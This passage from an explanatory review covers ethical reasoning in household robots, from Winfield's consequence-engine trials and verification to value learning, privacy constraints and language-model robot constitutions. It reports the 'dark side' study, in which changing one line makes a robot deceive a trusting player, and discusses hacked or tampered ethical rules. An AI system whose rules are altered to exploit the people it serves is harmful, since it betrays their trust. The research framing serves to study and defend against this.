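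The successful runs depended heavily on luck. The robots never started in exactly the same positions or at exactly the same moment, so the engine sometimes detected one danger first and A started moving before the second appeared. In three runs, A finished early enough to reach the other stand-in too.

A rule telling A to finish any rescue it had begun would probably have prevented most of the failures, while leaving the choice of whom to save to chance, as in the successful runs. A rule favouring the younger person or the robot's owner would stop the hesitation equally well but would be far more contentious. Winfield and colleagues deliberately added no rule because they considered such a choice a matter for ethics, not engineering. That is reasonable in a laboratory, but if a robot is sold without a rule, the omission still affects how it treats people. In these trials, A had no such rule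 and left both to fall 14 times.

A tie-breaking rule also wouldn't help much outside the mother's bedroom. H and H2 faced the same harm, so the engine could compare them on one scale. The robot in the corridor has to compare a possible injury with an intrusion, and it has no common scale on which the two could tie.

A design can also contain priorities that nobody chose. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt the two-person problem as a program on a five-by-five grid. At each step, each person had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. One person never fell in, while the second fell in about 72% of the time. Nobody had ranked the two people, but the robot always began by moving to the far corner because that was the safe square nearest its destination. From there, the hole lay between the robot and the second person.

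### One changed line in the shell game

A robot that can predict what will help someone can also predict what will hurt her. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2018) demonstrates this with the shell game, a street swindle in which the player bets on which cup hides a ball. One NAO humanoid robot stood in for the player and another was her assistant. Two spots on the floor served as the cups, and only the assistant knew which one would win.

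About once a second, the assistant worked out from the player's direction which spot she was heading for. It then simulated five actions: doing nothing, walking to either spot, and pointing to either spot. The simulation assumed that she would go wherever it pointed. For each outcome, the program calculated a desirability *q* for the player and another for the assistant:

*q* = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

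Here *d* is the distance in metres between the robot's final position and the losing spot. A player who ends up on the losing spot gets a *q* of about 0.08, and one who ends up a metre away gets almost 1. The program then combined the two desirabilities into a single score for each action and enforced the highest-scoring action if the best and worst scores differed by more than 0.2.

Vanderelst and Winfield wrote three versions, which differed only in the line that calculates the single value.

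| Version | Value to maximise | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The player's *q* | Points to the winning spot if she is heading for the losing one, and otherwise does nothing |
| Competitive | The assistant's own *q* | Walks to the winning spot itself, blocking her if she is on her way there |
| Aggressive | The player's *q* with a minus sign | Points to the losing spot if she is heading for the winning one, and otherwise does nothing |

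The aggressive assistant gains nothing from her loss. It needs to know the same things about her as the ethical assistant does, including that she trusts it.

In 2016, Winfield thought the benefits of ethical robots far outweighed the risks, and he wanted robots to authenticate their ethics with a secure server (*The dark side of ethical robots*, Robohub). By 2018, he had very serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars (*Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all*, Robohub).

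The 2018 paper gives three reasons for the doubts. A dishonest manufacturer could slip in behaviour that exploits its customers. Users or support engineers could choose bad settings, by mistake or on purpose. And hackers could change the rules, which Vanderelst and Winfield consider the most serious risk. They accept that a car without explicit ethics can also be hacked, but argue that explicit ethics makes hacking easier because it concentrates the robot's behaviour in a small number of rules.

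The experiment supports only part of this argument. It shows how little someone who already controls the code has to change, but it doesn't compare that with the work of corrupting a robot that has no ethical rules. Almost any robot that moves among people has to predict where they are going, if only to avoid them, so a robot without ethical rules would usually still make predictions that an attacker could misuse.

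The proposed safeguards also have drawbacks in a home. Vanderelst and Winfield think the best protection against bad settings is to have no adjustable ethics settings. Alcaraz would lock only the most sensitive norms. If the manufacturer locks everything, the mother cannot decide that keeping her door closed matters more than her son's worries, and the firm's priorities apply in every house it sells to. In the 2018 version, a robot that fails its check with the secure server keeps running without its explicit ethics. If a burglar cut the internet connection, the robot might no longer go to anyone's aid.

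### Decisions that a program can check

In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues (2019) dropped the single value because they considered it hard for people to understand and hard to verify. Their robot still simulates its options but compares them on one measure at a time. It first compares how far each option keeps the person from danger. If the options are tied or all good enough, it compares how close each brings the robot to a destination the person has ordered it to reach, and after that how far each keeps the robot itself from danger. The order follows Asimov's three laws, which the researchers use as a familiar ethical code for testing the robot, without recommending them.

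If none of the ordinary options keeps the person safe, a planner adds three points where the robot could intercept her. This lets the robot start a rescue, which a component that can only veto actions cannot do. An "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder, logs the options, their scores and the reasoning behind each choice.

In one demonstration with NAO robots, a robot standing in for a person ordered a second robot to walk to a dangerous object, then started walking towards the object itself. The second robot delayed carrying out the order and blocked the stand-in's path. Once the stand-in had stopped, the second robot obeyed and walked to the object.

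Formal verification means proving that a system has a stated property. Bremner and colleagues used a model checker, a program that explores every combination of inputs the decision-making component could receive. One property they proved is that the robot never chooses an option that puts the person in significant danger when another option would put her in less. When the robot had two options, each proof took under a minute. When it had three, the researchers gave up after a week. They then added assumptions about the inputs, for instance that if one option beats a second and the second beats a third, the first also beats the third. With these assumptions, the proofs took 64 to 76 hours.

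Such a check would catch the aggressive shell-game robot, because a program that chose actions to harm the player would fail it. It would not stop someone from altering the program afterwards. It also might not fix the hesitation in the hole experiment, because a robot could make a defensible choice every second and still keep changing direction. Bremner and colleagues accept that no proof can show that a robot in an unpredictable world always does the right thing. The proof shows only that the robot chooses properly given its beliefs, which may be wrong.

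One of those beliefs was that the person does not know which object is dangerous. The robot would therefore block someone who walked towards the dangerous object on purpose, without asking her about it. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, suggest a more respectful approach for a home robot whose owner smokes. It could make sure that she knows the risks and, if she does, let her smoke.

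### A fall takes seconds, a recording may take years

All these robots predicted positions and movements. The same method could work if the mother walked towards the top of the stairs in the dark. The engine would need her position, her speed and the location of the top step's edge, and the fall would happen within the ten seconds it simulates. If its estimate of her speed were wrong, the next cycle would correct it.

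The engine could protect some of her privacy in the same way. A simulator can predict what the robot's camera would see along each route, so the robot could take the one that keeps the bathroom out of view. It could also give a lower score to actions that involve entering a closed room. These measures would protect privacy as seclusion reasonably well, because seclusion depends largely on where the robot is and where it looks.

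The harm of a recording is much harder to simulate. Suppose the robot in the corridor considers recording the quarrel. Ten seconds later, the recording has hurt nobody. To give the action a score, the engine would have to predict:

- who will obtain the recording, including people who have never been in the house;
- what they will do with it, such as whether the son will use his uncle's words in the dispute over the will;
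- how much the mother and her brother will mind, given the norms about who may hear a family quarrel;
- whether she will unplug the robot when she finds out;
- how likely it is that the man is a burglar, in which case the recording could be valuable evidence.

If one of these predictions is wrong, the error won't show up in the next half-second, and by the time someone notices it, the robot can't undo the recording.

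Dennis and Fisher similarly think that simulating information flows might be enough to assess privacy risks on social media, but is unlikely to be enough for small groups such as families and health workers. They propose a separate component to gather evidence on each ethical concern, and an "arbiter" to weigh the results. A robot could then judge privacy without simulation, but they had not yet built the system or specified what method it would use instead. Dennis and colleagues had already conceded in 2015 that their engine treated an outcome as equally bad in all circumstances, which made it too simple for conflicts between privacy and reporting in the home.

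A designer could skip the prediction and give every recording made without consent a fixed score of, say, 4. The engine would still run, but the score would be a norm expressed as a number and would not depend on the simulation. It would also be the same whether the robot recorded a burglary or a family quarrel.

A more basic problem is that, on Nissenbaum's account of privacy, an information flow can violate the norms of its setting whether or not anyone suffers later. If the son listened to the recording once, deleted it and never mentioned it, an engine that predicted all of this perfectly could still score the recording as harmless, though his mother might reasonably disagree.

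Researchers still refer to hand-written simulations. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation of Risk-Based Ethical Decision Making Models* (2025) reviews ethical machines with a formal evaluation, including the 2015 version of Winfield's engine. It also describes an "ethical Turing test", in which researchers compare a machine's choice with the one an ethicist would make in the same dilemma. This test may be more practical for privacy because researchers don't have to wait for harm to occur.

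An engineer could instead use a learned world model, a neural network trained on recorded experience to predict what follows an action. It might better predict the movements of people who do not walk in straight lines. A model can learn from home footage how people fall, but not who watched the footage afterwards. To learn that, it would need data on what happened to recordings for months or years after they left the house, and collecting that data would mean watching the people whose privacy the robot was supposed to protect.

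## A robot that learns how its partner weighs competing goals

Winfield's robots compared outcomes using scores their designers had written. A robot could instead estimate from a person's choices how much each goal matters to her. The usual technique is inverse reinforcement learning, and Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published an early version of it in 2000. Unlike the reinforcement learning in Alcaraz's simulated taxi, inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it.

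Besides the person's behaviour, the algorithm needs a model of how that behaviour relates to the reward, as *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) explains. A common model assumes that people usually choose the better option, and that they make fewer mistakes when one option is much better than the other.

### From one choice to a weight

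Suppose the robot in the mother's house can alert a guard at a security firm when it hears something odd at night. It can stream video to him or send a silhouette, a moving outline that shows how many people are in the room but not their faces or clothes. A designer has scored each option from 0 to 1 on security and on privacy.

| Option | Security | Privacy | Total if *w* = 0.5 | Total if *w* = 0.8 |
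|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stream video | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Send a silhouette | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

The mother puts weight *w* on security and 1 − *w* on privacy. Each total is the security score times *w* plus the privacy score times 1 − *w*, which gives 0.2 + 0.7*w* for the video and 0.8 − 0.2*w* for the silhouette. The two are equal when *w* is 2/3, and the silhouette is better for her when *w* is lower.

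The robot doesn't know *w*, so it needs the model of how she chooses:

*P*(*a*) ∝ exp(*βU*(*a*))

*P*(*a*) is the probability that she chooses action *a*, and *U*(*a*) is the action's utility, which here is its total in the table. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The robot calculates exp(*βU*) for every option and divides each result by the sum of all the results, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The number *β* measures how reliably she picks the better option. *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) explains that she chooses at random when *β* is 0 and almost always takes the best option when *β* is very large.

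After each choice, the robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule. It multiplies its earlier belief in each possible weight by the probability of her choice under that weight, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the robot considers only *w* = 0.5 and *w* = 0.8, starts with equal belief in each, and uses *β* = 5. If she picks the silhouette, that choice has a probability of 0.68 under the first weight and 0.35 under the second. The robot's belief in *w* = 0.5 rises from 0.5 to 0.68 / (0.68 + 0.35), or about 0.66. A second silhouette choice would raise it to 0.79, and five in a row would raise it to 0.96.

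The result depends heavily on *β*. With *β* = 50, a single choice of the silhouette would push the belief above 0.99, even if she had pressed the wrong button. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) shows that too high a value makes a robot overconfident in people's choices, so it may take their mistakes as evidence of what they value. The robot can't work out *β* just from how often she chooses the silhouette. A fairly careful person with *w* = 0.5 and *β* = 5 would choose it 68% of the time, and so would a careless person with *β* = 1.25 who gives security no weight. To tell them apart, the robot would have to offer them other options or get information from elsewhere.

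The robot's choice also depends on the designer's scores. An outline can still show someone undressing, so another designer might give the silhouette only 0.5 for privacy. The point at which video becomes better would then drop from 2/3 to 1/2. Even with the mother's weights, the firm would still decide what counts as a loss of privacy and how large it is.

### Searching a town for gunmen

In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024) tested whether people get on better with a robot that weighs competing goals as they do. In the study, 54 students at the University of Michigan each played a soldier searching 40 sites in a simulated town for gunmen. At each site a drone estimated the danger, and the system then recommended either sending in an armoured robot first or going straight in. Deploying the armoured robot took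 about 15 seconds. A soldier who went in without it lost 5 points of health if there was a gunman inside.

The students had to save both health and time, and nobody told them how to balance the two. Every student played three missions, one with each of these strategies, in an order that varied between students:

- The **non-learner** assumed that the student had the same weights as the system.
- The **non-adaptive learner** estimated the student's weights and used them to predict how she would respond, but it still based its advice on its own weights.
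- The **adaptive learner** estimated the student's weights and adopted them.

The system learned with the formula above, plus a term for trust. In the model, the student follows the advice with probability *t*, her trust on a scale from 0 to 1, and otherwise makes her own choice. If the choice formula gives the recommended action probability *q*, she takes that action with total probability *t* + (1 − *t*)*q*.

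Obedience is therefore weak evidence of what someone wants. If the mother's robot recommended the silhouette and her trust were 0.9, her acceptance would raise the robot's belief in *w* = 0.5 only from 0.50 to 0.51. If she refused and asked for video, that belief would fall to 0.33.

Bhat and colleagues ran two experiments that differed in the system's prior, the belief it held before seeing any of a student's choices. In the first, with 30 students, the prior came from earlier players of the same game, who mostly cared more about health. In the second, with 24 different students, the prior treated every weight as equally likely.

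| Average result | Non-learner | Non-adaptive learner | Adaptive learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, good prior | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Trust, no useful prior | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Advice taken (of 40), good prior | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Advice taken (of 40), no useful prior | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Team performance, good prior | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| Team performance, no useful prior | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

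Adopting the student's weights raised trust when the system had no good prior. With a good prior, it made no significant difference to trust, and students were less willing to rely on the adaptive learner than on the non-learner. Bhat and colleagues suspect that even small adjustments made the advice less predictable.

Team performance did not differ significantly in either experiment. The university's press release, *Building trust between humans and robots when managing conflicting objectives* (University of Michigan, 2024), claims that performance improved, but the improvement was in the students' impression of how well they were doing. They usually had enough information to decide for themselves, and they made similar choices whatever the system recommended. The adaptive learner gave them more advice they agreed with, so it could presumably have won a reckless student's trust by recommending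 reckless actions.

The adaptive learner without a good prior earned less trust (0.65) than the non-learner did in the first experiment (0.73), although comparing them is risky because the two experiments used different people. A decent estimate of what people in general want may help at least as much as learning about each person separately. For privacy, surveys of what people tolerate could supply such an estimate. It would probably fit people less well than the estimate used in Michigan, where everyone was a student at the same university.

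In a companion chapter, *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), the same team simulated many pairs of people and robots. Mismatched weights damaged trust a lot when 70% of the sites held a threat, but much less when 30% did. In a house where burglaries are rare, a family might therefore trust a robot with badly mismatched weights for years before discovering the mismatch.

In the simulation, too, matching weights did not guarantee trust. Trust was generally low when the person and the robot were both extremely cautious. The robot based its advice on expected outcomes, but the person judged that advice by what actually happened, and most precautions looked like a waste of time afterwards. The chapter suggests that a robot should perhaps not fully adopt such a person's weights.

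Later studies have had mixed results. In one, published in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), robots had either a correct or an incorrect model of their partner's attitude to risk. The incorrect model lowered trust and, unlike in the Michigan research, also lowered measured team performance, both in simulation and with real people.

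Pusceddu, Abbo and colleagues (2025), in *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?*, sat 17 people in front of two talking robot heads and asked them to choose words for sets of pictures. One head related the pictures to human experience, and the other commented on things like the colours. Participants could tell which head was meant to be aware of values and looked at it more, but their choices didn't clearly favour either. The heads differed only in their scripted remarks, and neither had learned how anyone weighs competing goals, so the experiment tests how people respond to a robot that sounds aware of values.

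They also found that when both heads disagreed with a participant, the participant changed the answer in about a quarter of the trials. This is a problem for a robot that learns people's preferences from their choices. If the mother's robot told her every evening that video was safer, some of the preferences it learned from her could reflect its own advice.

### Asking other people what the robot should do

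The Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank, instead asks many people, including some who may never meet the robot. AJung Moon, one of its founders, describes its pilot study in *What should a robot do?* (Robohub, 2014). A delivery robot reaches a lift that it can't share with the person using it or waiting for it. The robot can give way, do nothing, tell the person that it needs the lift, or explain its errand and ask whether the person is in a hurry.

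Eight people ranked these four behaviours by how appropriate they were in 12 versions of the scene. The versions differed in whether the mail was urgent, whether the person was inside the lift or waiting outside, and whether the person was carrying nothing, carrying heavy things or using a wheelchair. A learning program then tried out behaviours in each version, with the largest reward for the top-ranked behaviour and the largest penalty for the lowest-ranked, until it reliably chose the top-ranked one. The researchers put the result on a PR2, a wheeled robot with two arms.

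When the mail was urgent, the eight respondents' favourite option was always to talk to the person, even if the person used a wheelchair, and when it was ordinary, their favourite was always to give way. So for urgent mail, they left the decision about who should get the lift partly to the person there, which seems sensible for a question about a stranger's needs.

Testing the method on eight people shows that it runs, but the sample is far too small to establish what the public wants. The robot also learned only a table of 12 situations and responses, without any weights behind it. If someone arrived with a pram, the robot would have to treat the case as the most similar of those 12 situations. Rankings can be used to learn weights, however. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) describes methods that use Bayes' rule to update a belief about a person's weights from how she ranks a robot's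 behaviours.

Poll answers can also depend on how the question is put. A later poll by the initiative, which drew 325 responses, described a care robot whose patient, a 68-year-old alcoholic, asks for a drink against her doctor's advice (Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015)). More than three-quarters of respondents said the robot should fetch it at least sometimes if she owned the robot, compared with fewer than half if someone else owned it. Yet when asked directly whether ownership should matter, respondents split evenly.

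A robot trained on the answers about the drink would learn to defer to owners, while one trained on answers to the direct question would learn no clear rule. The difference is serious for the mother. If most people's answers followed the same pattern for a bedroom door, a robot trained on them would give her wishes less weight in her own home because her son had bought the robot.

### Habit and ignorance

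Learning from choices assumes that a person's choices express what she wants. But the mother may leave the robot on video because that is the default. If she has never opened the settings, she doesn't know the silhouette exists, so leaving the robot on video doesn't mean she has rejected it.

The robot would still count the first night as a choice of video over a silhouette, and its belief in *w* = 0.8 would rise to 0.67. Its average estimate of *w* would go from 0.65 to 0.70, past the 2/3 mark, so after one night it would conclude that she prefers video. After five such nights it would be 97% confident that *w* = 0.8. *I Know What You Meant* (2020) examines how a robot can learn the wrong objective by misjudging which options the person had. It proposes that the robot err towards underestimating the person's options. If the robot assumed that the mother could only have chosen video, it would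 learn nothing from those nights, which is better than learning something false.

She may also misunderstand where the video goes. Perhaps she thinks her son watches it, when a contractor does and the firm keeps a copy. Her choice would then be reasonable given her beliefs, but the robot would infer that she cares little about privacy.

The list of options can also distort the result. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) mentions a problem with how the choice formula handles irrelevant alternatives, which the economist Gérard Debreu raised in 1960. Suppose the firm adds a second video option that differs from the first only in the colour of its border. For someone with *w* = 0.5 and *β* = 5, the formula now predicts that she picks the silhouette 51% of the time, down from 68%. Her values haven't changed, and no real person would switch to video just because it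 came with a choice of border colours.

Designers can replace the formula with a better model of how people choose. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the Bayesian method also works with models of irrational behaviour. A designer could include, for instance, the probability that the mother has never looked at the settings. But the designer has to think of each explanation beforehand and estimate how likely it is.

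A simpler remedy is for the robot to ask the mother. At breakfast, it could tell her that a guard had seen her face in the night and ask whether an outline would have been enough. It wouldn't need to ask if it were already confident that *w* was well below 2/3, because her answer wouldn't change what it did.

Recent work suggests that how a robot asks for corrections affects how well it learns. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) compared three ways of getting people to correct a robot that had learned the wrong reward. People could demonstrate the task without guidance, see the path the robot would take, or hear which feature of the task the robot had misunderstood. Naming the feature improved the reward most, although part of the gain may have come from how the robot weighted those demonstrations. Some participants still preferred to see the path because it gave them something concrete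 to fix. Naming the feature may suit privacy better, since "I have not been taking into account who watches the video" is easy to say but hard to show as a path.

Asking works badly during an emergency. If the robot calls through the bedroom door to ask whether the mother wants video or a silhouette, a burglar will hear the question too.

### When the situation changes

Bhat and colleagues assumed that a student's weights stayed the same throughout a mission. The university's press release says they wanted to drop this assumption, and explains that someone who is running out of time may start taking more risks.

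Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu argue in *Context Matters* (2025) that a change in context often alters how much some feature of the situation matters, but not the person's underlying preference. A cook who cares about safety wants a robot arm to keep away from a hot stove. When the stove is cold, the arm's distance from it doesn't matter, but the cook cares about safety as much as before. A robot that treated the two situations as separate tasks would have to learn her preferences twice.

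Their robot therefore learns in two stages. It first shows the person two situations and asks which is better on one feature, such as the robot's distance from the stove. The answers teach it how the setting changes the importance of that feature. It then asks which situation the person prefers overall. In simulations with a robot arm, this method needed a tenth as many preference questions as earlier methods to reach the same accuracy. In a study, 12 people were able to teach the robot their own preferences this way.

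For the mother's robot, this would mean adjusting the privacy scores to the setting. Video of an empty corridor barely affects her privacy, so its score should be near 1, while video of her getting out of the bath should score close to 0. Her *w* could stay the same in both cases. But if burglars broke into the house next door, she might start to care more about security in general, and then *w* itself would change. Another limit is that Forsey-Smerek and colleagues worked with stoves, cups and knives, where people can easily see what has changed. It is much harder to show who may watch a recording in a picture of two situations.

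In *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation*, Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues propose letting people state such preferences in ordinary language. Large pretrained models would help the robot apply them to where and how it moves. The mother could then say "not while I'm dressing" instead of comparing pictures.

### Privacy as a limit

Weighting the two goals implies that the mother would give up some privacy for enough extra security. Even with *w* = 0.5, she would accept video if the silhouette provided too little security. If the room were so dark that the silhouette's security score fell from 0.6 to 0.2, its total would be 0.50 against 0.55 for the video, and the formula would predict that she switches.

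Some people think about privacy differently. Another woman might refuse video in her bedroom no matter how useless the silhouette was. On ordinary nights both women would choose the silhouette, so a robot that only watched their choices could not tell that their values differed. It might not find out until it had streamed video of the second woman to a guard.

The usual reply is to combine learned weights with hard constraints, which rule out certain actions whatever their total score. *Human-Robot Interaction in Embodied Intelligence Demands a Shift From Static Privacy Controls* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a robot that maximises its task reward minus *λC*, where *C* is the privacy cost of the robot's actions and *λ* is how much the user cares about privacy. The robot learns both from the user. A remark such as "that's private" gives one action a very high *C*, and turning the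 robot to face the wall counts as a weaker hint. An instruction never to look at the papers on a desk creates a forbidden region.

Unusually, *C* also depends on what the robot infers. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a robot that sees a special diet, a glucose monitor and an insulin pen and infers that someone has diabetes. None of the three observations is very sensitive, but the inference is, and it stays in the robot's memory even if the robot never mentions it. Zhang and colleagues make this proposal in a position paper and report no experiment.

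Someone has to set a robot's hard constraints, and those constraints can produce the wrong behavior. In 2021, the Open Roboethics initiative helped run a competition to design an ethical home robot (Robohub, *RO-MAN Roboethics Competition*, 2021). The imaginary household consisted of a single mother who works as a police officer, her teenage daughter, the daughter's boyfriend, a baby and a dog. Only one team submitted a full entry. Its robot, Jeeves, followed fixed rules and acted on the mother's behalf. It would not bring anyone alcohol while she was out, and it would hand her work documents only to her.

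It would also give her gun to nobody else. One of the judges, the business ethicist Tae Wan Kim, asked what should happen if an armed thief broke in and the daughter needed the gun to defend herself (Robohub's *Should a home robot follow what the mom says?* (2021)). The team could add an exception for thieves, but then the robot would have to judge how likely it was that someone in the house was a thief, so the rule would again depend on the kind of weighing it was supposed to prevent.

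The initiative also polled 172 people living in the United States or Canada about Jeeves. About 60% disliked the assumption that the mother's intentions and choices are always good. More respondents seemed to value privacy than physical safety, although the team had put preventing harm first. The initiative thought they might have doubted that a home robot could hurt anyone.

### People whose choices the robot never sees

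The mother's robot might learn her weights perfectly and still treat her brother badly. He arrived that afternoon, so he has made no choices for the robot to learn from, and the privacy score in the table describes a designer's idea of her privacy. If she cared little about being filmed, the robot would stream video of him to the guard as well. This problem couldn't arise in the Michigan game, because the health and time at stake belonged to the student's own mission and there were no passers-by in the houses.

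A robot could combine the weights of several people, for example by averaging them. If the mother has *w* = 0.5 and her son has *w* = 0.8, the average is 0.65 and the robot sends the guard a silhouette. Adding a daughter who agrees with the son raises the average to 0.70, and the robot streams video. Adding the brother, with *w* = 0.2, lowers it to 0.575, and the robot sends a silhouette again. Whoever chooses which people to include therefore largely decides the outcome. Averaging also gives no extra weight to the woman whose bedroom it is, so her two worried children could outvote her.

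Zhang and colleagues leave conflicts between users as an open problem. Their example is a parent who wants the robot to monitor a room where a teenager wants privacy. They suggest a fixed hierarchy of users or some form of negotiation. Someone would have to write the hierarchy, as with the Jiminy rankings. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a robot may learn a rule in a home office and break it when a guest walks in.

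Polling at least lets people answer from the bystander's point of view. Respondents in the lift study could imagine waiting with heavy bags while a robot demanded the lift, though they were guessing what a stranger would want. The behaviour they liked best for urgent mail also works in a house. When the brother put down his suitcase, the robot could have told him that it listens at night and may call a guard, and asked whether he minded. His answer would have been its first information about his wishes. If he had said he minded, the robot would still have needed a rule for whether a guest can overrule his sister, and it could not have learned that rule by watching her choices.

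## Household robots run by vision-language models

The robots described so far could only use what people had prepared for them, such as a norm, a danger score or a short list of options with numbers assigned to them. A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text and answers in text. Developers can give it a camera image, describe the situation in plain language and ask what the robot should do next. The model will give an answer even in situations the robot's builders never considered, such as finding a bedroom door closed.

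In the corridor outside the mother's room, the steps might go like this:

1. The robot's software takes a picture from its camera, which shows the corridor and the closed door.
2. It puts the picture into a prompt, the input to the model, along with some text. The text says that it is two in the morning, that two people are shouting behind the door, and that the resident has told the robot to stay out.
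3. It adds a list of actions the robot can carry out, such as knocking, opening the door, calling the son, recording the voices or moving on.
4. The model calculates which words are likely to come next and so produces an answer, for instance "knock".
5. Other software turns "knock" into movements of the arm.

None of these steps ranks safety against privacy. The robot's choice depends on patterns the model learned during training, mostly from text and pictures unrelated to robots. The people who chose that material influenced the robot's priorities, probably without meaning to. The decision is also harder to trace than in the Jiminy designs. If the son asks why the robot knocked, the model can generate a reason, but that reason may not describe the calculation that led to the knock.

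Developers who don't like a model's answers can train it further or reword the prompt. They usually try rewording first because it is much cheaper.

### Rules in plain English

In 2009, roboticists explained why they couldn't build Asimov's laws into a robot: "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) recall this remark in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* and point out that the obstacle is gone because language models accept rules in English. A robot constitution is a list of such rules that developers place at the start of the model's prompt.

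Google DeepMind's AutoRT (2024), which used a language model to assign tasks to robots, was an early system with written rules about safety and the robot's physical limits. The model used these rules to critique the tasks it proposed. Sermanet and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, object that hand-written rules will miss rare situations. They want robots to have "semantic safety", which means taking common-sense precautions too numerous to list in full, such as keeping soft toys off a hot stove and not serving peanuts to someone with a nut allergy.

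Their method produces the rules and the test questions together:

1. They take a random frame from videos of robots and people doing everyday tasks in homes and offices.
2. A vision-language model proposes a change that would make the scene risky, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw.
3. An image generator makes the change.
4. The vision-language model invents several contexts for the new picture. For each context it writes instructions with good, neutral and bad consequences, plus rules that would prevent the bad ones.

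The contexts are included because the same instruction can be fine in one setting and alarming in another. A demolition robot may well need to pick up a chainsaw to cut a table leg, but a robot butler clearing the dinner table does not.

The resulting benchmark, ASIMOV, also draws on hospital reports of injuries and includes a set of written dilemmas. It contains about 2.9 million instructions, nearly all for training. People labelled only 1,140 of them, all in the test set.

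In one example, a robot chef with a customer waiting is told to leave the kitchen with the stove on. Given a constitution, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered that this would break the rule about dealing with hazards, and suggested turning off the stove first. With the best generated constitution, a model's verdicts agreed with people's 84.3% of the time, more often than with no constitution or a human-written one. When models amended the rules automatically, agreement for one generated constitution rose from 68.7% to 80.6%. The amendments tended to make the rules more general.

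A very short, general constitution, such as an instruction to do what is best for humanity, relies on the underlying model already being aligned with human interests. Sermanet and colleagues found that a long, detailed one held up better when someone had tampered with the model or set it up to misbehave. They don't recommend a single constitution for all robots, because laws and customs differ. They value constitutions partly because people can read and edit them.

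This is an advantage over a danger score inside a simulator, because the mother could read the rules, or have her son read them to her, and ask for changes. But rules written in English can still conflict. The paper retells the Asimov story in which a robot is ordered to fetch fuel from a dangerous pool but must also protect itself, so it runs in circles around the pool. Winfield's robot behaved rather like this when it turned back and forth between two people it could have saved.

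In the stove example, the check is whether one instruction breaks the constitution. In the corridor, a constitution might require the robot to help people in danger and to stay out of rooms when asked. Either going in or leaving could break one of these rules, so a check of this kind might reject both. The hospital reports are also a poor source of rules about privacy, because a privacy violation such as a robot sending a video of a woman to her son would not put her in hospital.

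### How RobotValues was made

In *ROBOTVALUES*, Han, Kim and Jo (2026) of Seoul National University test what models choose when several actions are reasonable. Their benchmark has 8,707 household scenes and 59,612 possible actions, about seven per scene. They produced the scenes almost entirely with language models and an image generator. Photographing real families in awkward moments would have been slow and would itself have invaded their privacy.

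Each scene starts from a real person's answers to the World Values Survey, with data from 64 countries. One example is a 53-year-old woman in a Libyan city who works part-time and lives with her unemployed husband and at least one of his parents. The researchers add a room and a time of day, and a language model writes a household situation in which a robot must make a decision.

Another prompt asks for 17 actions, each favouring a different value. Eight of the values come from the review by Abbo and colleagues and ten from a list of household robot norms by Li and colleagues. Privacy is in both, so the total is 17.

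In the paper's main example, a robot is assigned to monitor an older woman, who is struggling on her way to the bathroom while her husband is out in the yard. The robot could go over and offer help, stay nearby, or call her husband. A language model predicts how each person would react to each action and classifies the reaction as support, opposition, mixed or neutral. It then uses these reactions to name the value that each action puts first.

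For this scene, the reactions might look like the ones below. They are invented here to show the format.

| Action | The woman | Her husband |
|---|---|---|
| Offer help | Opposes: "I can manage, and I don't want company in there." | Supports: "That's what we bought it for." |
| Stay nearby | Supports: "It can wait outside the door." | Mixed: "Fine, unless she falls." |
| Call the husband | Mixed: "He'll fuss, but I'd rather have him than the robot." | Supports: "I'd want to know." |

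Han and colleagues label the call to the husband "immediate physical safety from falling" and say that staying nearby favours the woman's autonomy. Such specific labels are hard to count, so GPT-5.4-mini, a small language model, also sorted every action into one of Li's ten norms.

| Norm | Definition in the benchmark | Share of actions |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Protect humans from danger | 27.0% |
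| Accommodation | Accommodate human behaviour | 22.1% |
| Consideration | Consider human feelings | 14.9% |
| Privacy | Protect human privacy | 8.1% |
| Efficiency | Complete the task efficiently | 7.8% |
| Honesty | Tell the truth | 7.0% |
| Compliance | Obey social rules | 5.4% |
| Command | Follow the owner's commands | 3.6% |
| Loyalty | Maximise the owner's interests | 2.7% |
| Security | Safeguard sensitive information | 1.4% |

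"Security" in this table means information security. Protecting the mother from a burglar would count as safety. The researchers also sorted the actions by Schwartz's theory of basic values, where "security" means the safety and stability of society, relationships and oneself. Under that definition, 37% of the actions count as security. A finding that the models neglect security could therefore refer to either definition.

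The final stage turns each scene into a picture from the robot's viewpoint, with no part of the robot visible. GPT-5.4-mini checked the material at each stage by answering yes-or-no questions. The researchers had first asked it for ratings from 1 to 5, but it gave at least a 4 more than 85% of the time. Of the 16,000 scenes, 10,073 remained when the researchers published their first results, and they later removed another 1,366 after checking the pictures by eye.

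### Scoring what the models choose

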